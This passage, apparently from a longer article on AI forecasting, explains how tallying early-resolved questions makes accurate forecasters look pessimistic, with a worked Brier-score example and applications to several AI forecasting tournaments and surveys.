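Other forecasts came true only on a generous reading. The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions, had predicted that a Chinese laboratory would overtake the American ones on a major leaderboard within a year. It counted this as correct because the Chinese model Kimi K3 took first place for web development in July, but acknowledged that the lead was on one task. It had also predicted that a film made largely with AI would win major audience praise and provoke a backlash. An AI short called *Thanksgiving Day* won a public vote at a festival, and a cinema chain then refused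 to show it. The backlash is easy to confirm, but the vote is weak evidence of major praise.

### Why early tallies make forecasters look pessimistic

A question about whether AI will do something before 2030 can resolve yes on any day before then, but it usually can't resolve no until the deadline. Counting the resolved questions early will therefore leave out most failures.

In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, each opened at the start of 2025, forecasters estimate the chance that a given milestone will arrive before 2030. Forty of the milestones arrive in time, eight in each of the five years. One forecaster gives every question 40%, which is exactly right, and a second gives every question 60%, which is too high.

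| Date of the tally | Resolved yes | Resolved no | Brier score for 40% | Brier score for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 16 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| End of 2028 | 32 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| After the deadline | 40 | 60 | 0.24 | 0.28 |

For five years, every question that resolves comes out yes, so the accurate forecaster looks far too pessimistic and the one who exaggerated has a much better score. The accurate forecaster moves ahead only once the 60 failures are counted.

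Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, found the same effect in a simulation of 100,000 events. The simulated forecaster had every probability exactly right, but its forecasts still looked too low until the last deadline had passed. He then examined 2,018 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. Only 35 of them had deadlines still in the future, but including them raised the measured frequency of yes at a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points.

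One remedy is to leave out every question whose deadline hasn't passed, even if its answer is already known. Metaculus does this for its public track record. A better solution is to collect forecasts for each year from the start. If the accurate forecaster above had also given every milestone a 16% chance by the end of 2026, the tally on that date would have covered all 100 questions, and 16 successes would have matched the forecast.

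The direction of the bias depends on the question's wording. A question about whether a record will stand until 2030, or whether a person will live to 100, can resolve "no" early but can resolve "yes" only at the deadline, so an early tally makes forecasters look too optimistic.

The AI Digest survey's final results are free of this bias because all its questions came due on the same day. Its interim report did have the bias, since in spring 2025 two of the four questions about OpenAI's risk ratings had already resolved yes and none could yet have resolved no. Prieto's findings should also be nearly free of it, because most of his questions asked for a number on a set date, and such questions resolve on schedule whether progress is fast or slow.

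In the 2022 tournament, the bias affects the Olympiad question, because participants forecast the year in which an AI would first win gold. If no AI had won by 2025, the question would still be open and would not be in the average. The bias doesn't affect the three benchmark questions, which were about scores at fixed dates. Without the Olympiad question, the average probability that superforecasters gave to what happened rises from 9.7% to 12.2%, and the experts' average rises from 24.6% to 30%. Both groups still underestimated AI, but by slightly less.

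One open question from the tournament is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does so in 2027, the superforecasters will have another well-known miss that year, but if he never does, they won't get credit for their forecast until 2030.

The Riemann forecasts are the most exposed to selection bias. People looked up the Metaculus date because the proof had arrived, and articles rarely mention forecasts for problems that are still unsolved. Those Riemann forecasts were wrong, but a fair measure of forecasters' pessimism about mathematics would include every open problem that had a forecast in July.

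The bias makes the leaders' record look better than it is, because a prediction can come true before its deadline but can't be counted as wrong until the deadline passes. Even so, their record is poor. An older paper, *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons*, found that people on Metaculus and a similar site, PredictionBook, significantly overestimated the chance of a yes. If its data included questions that had resolved early, the same bias means the true overestimate was even larger. But those questions covered all kinds of subjects, and forecasters who lowered all their probabilities in response would have done even worse on AI and mathematics.
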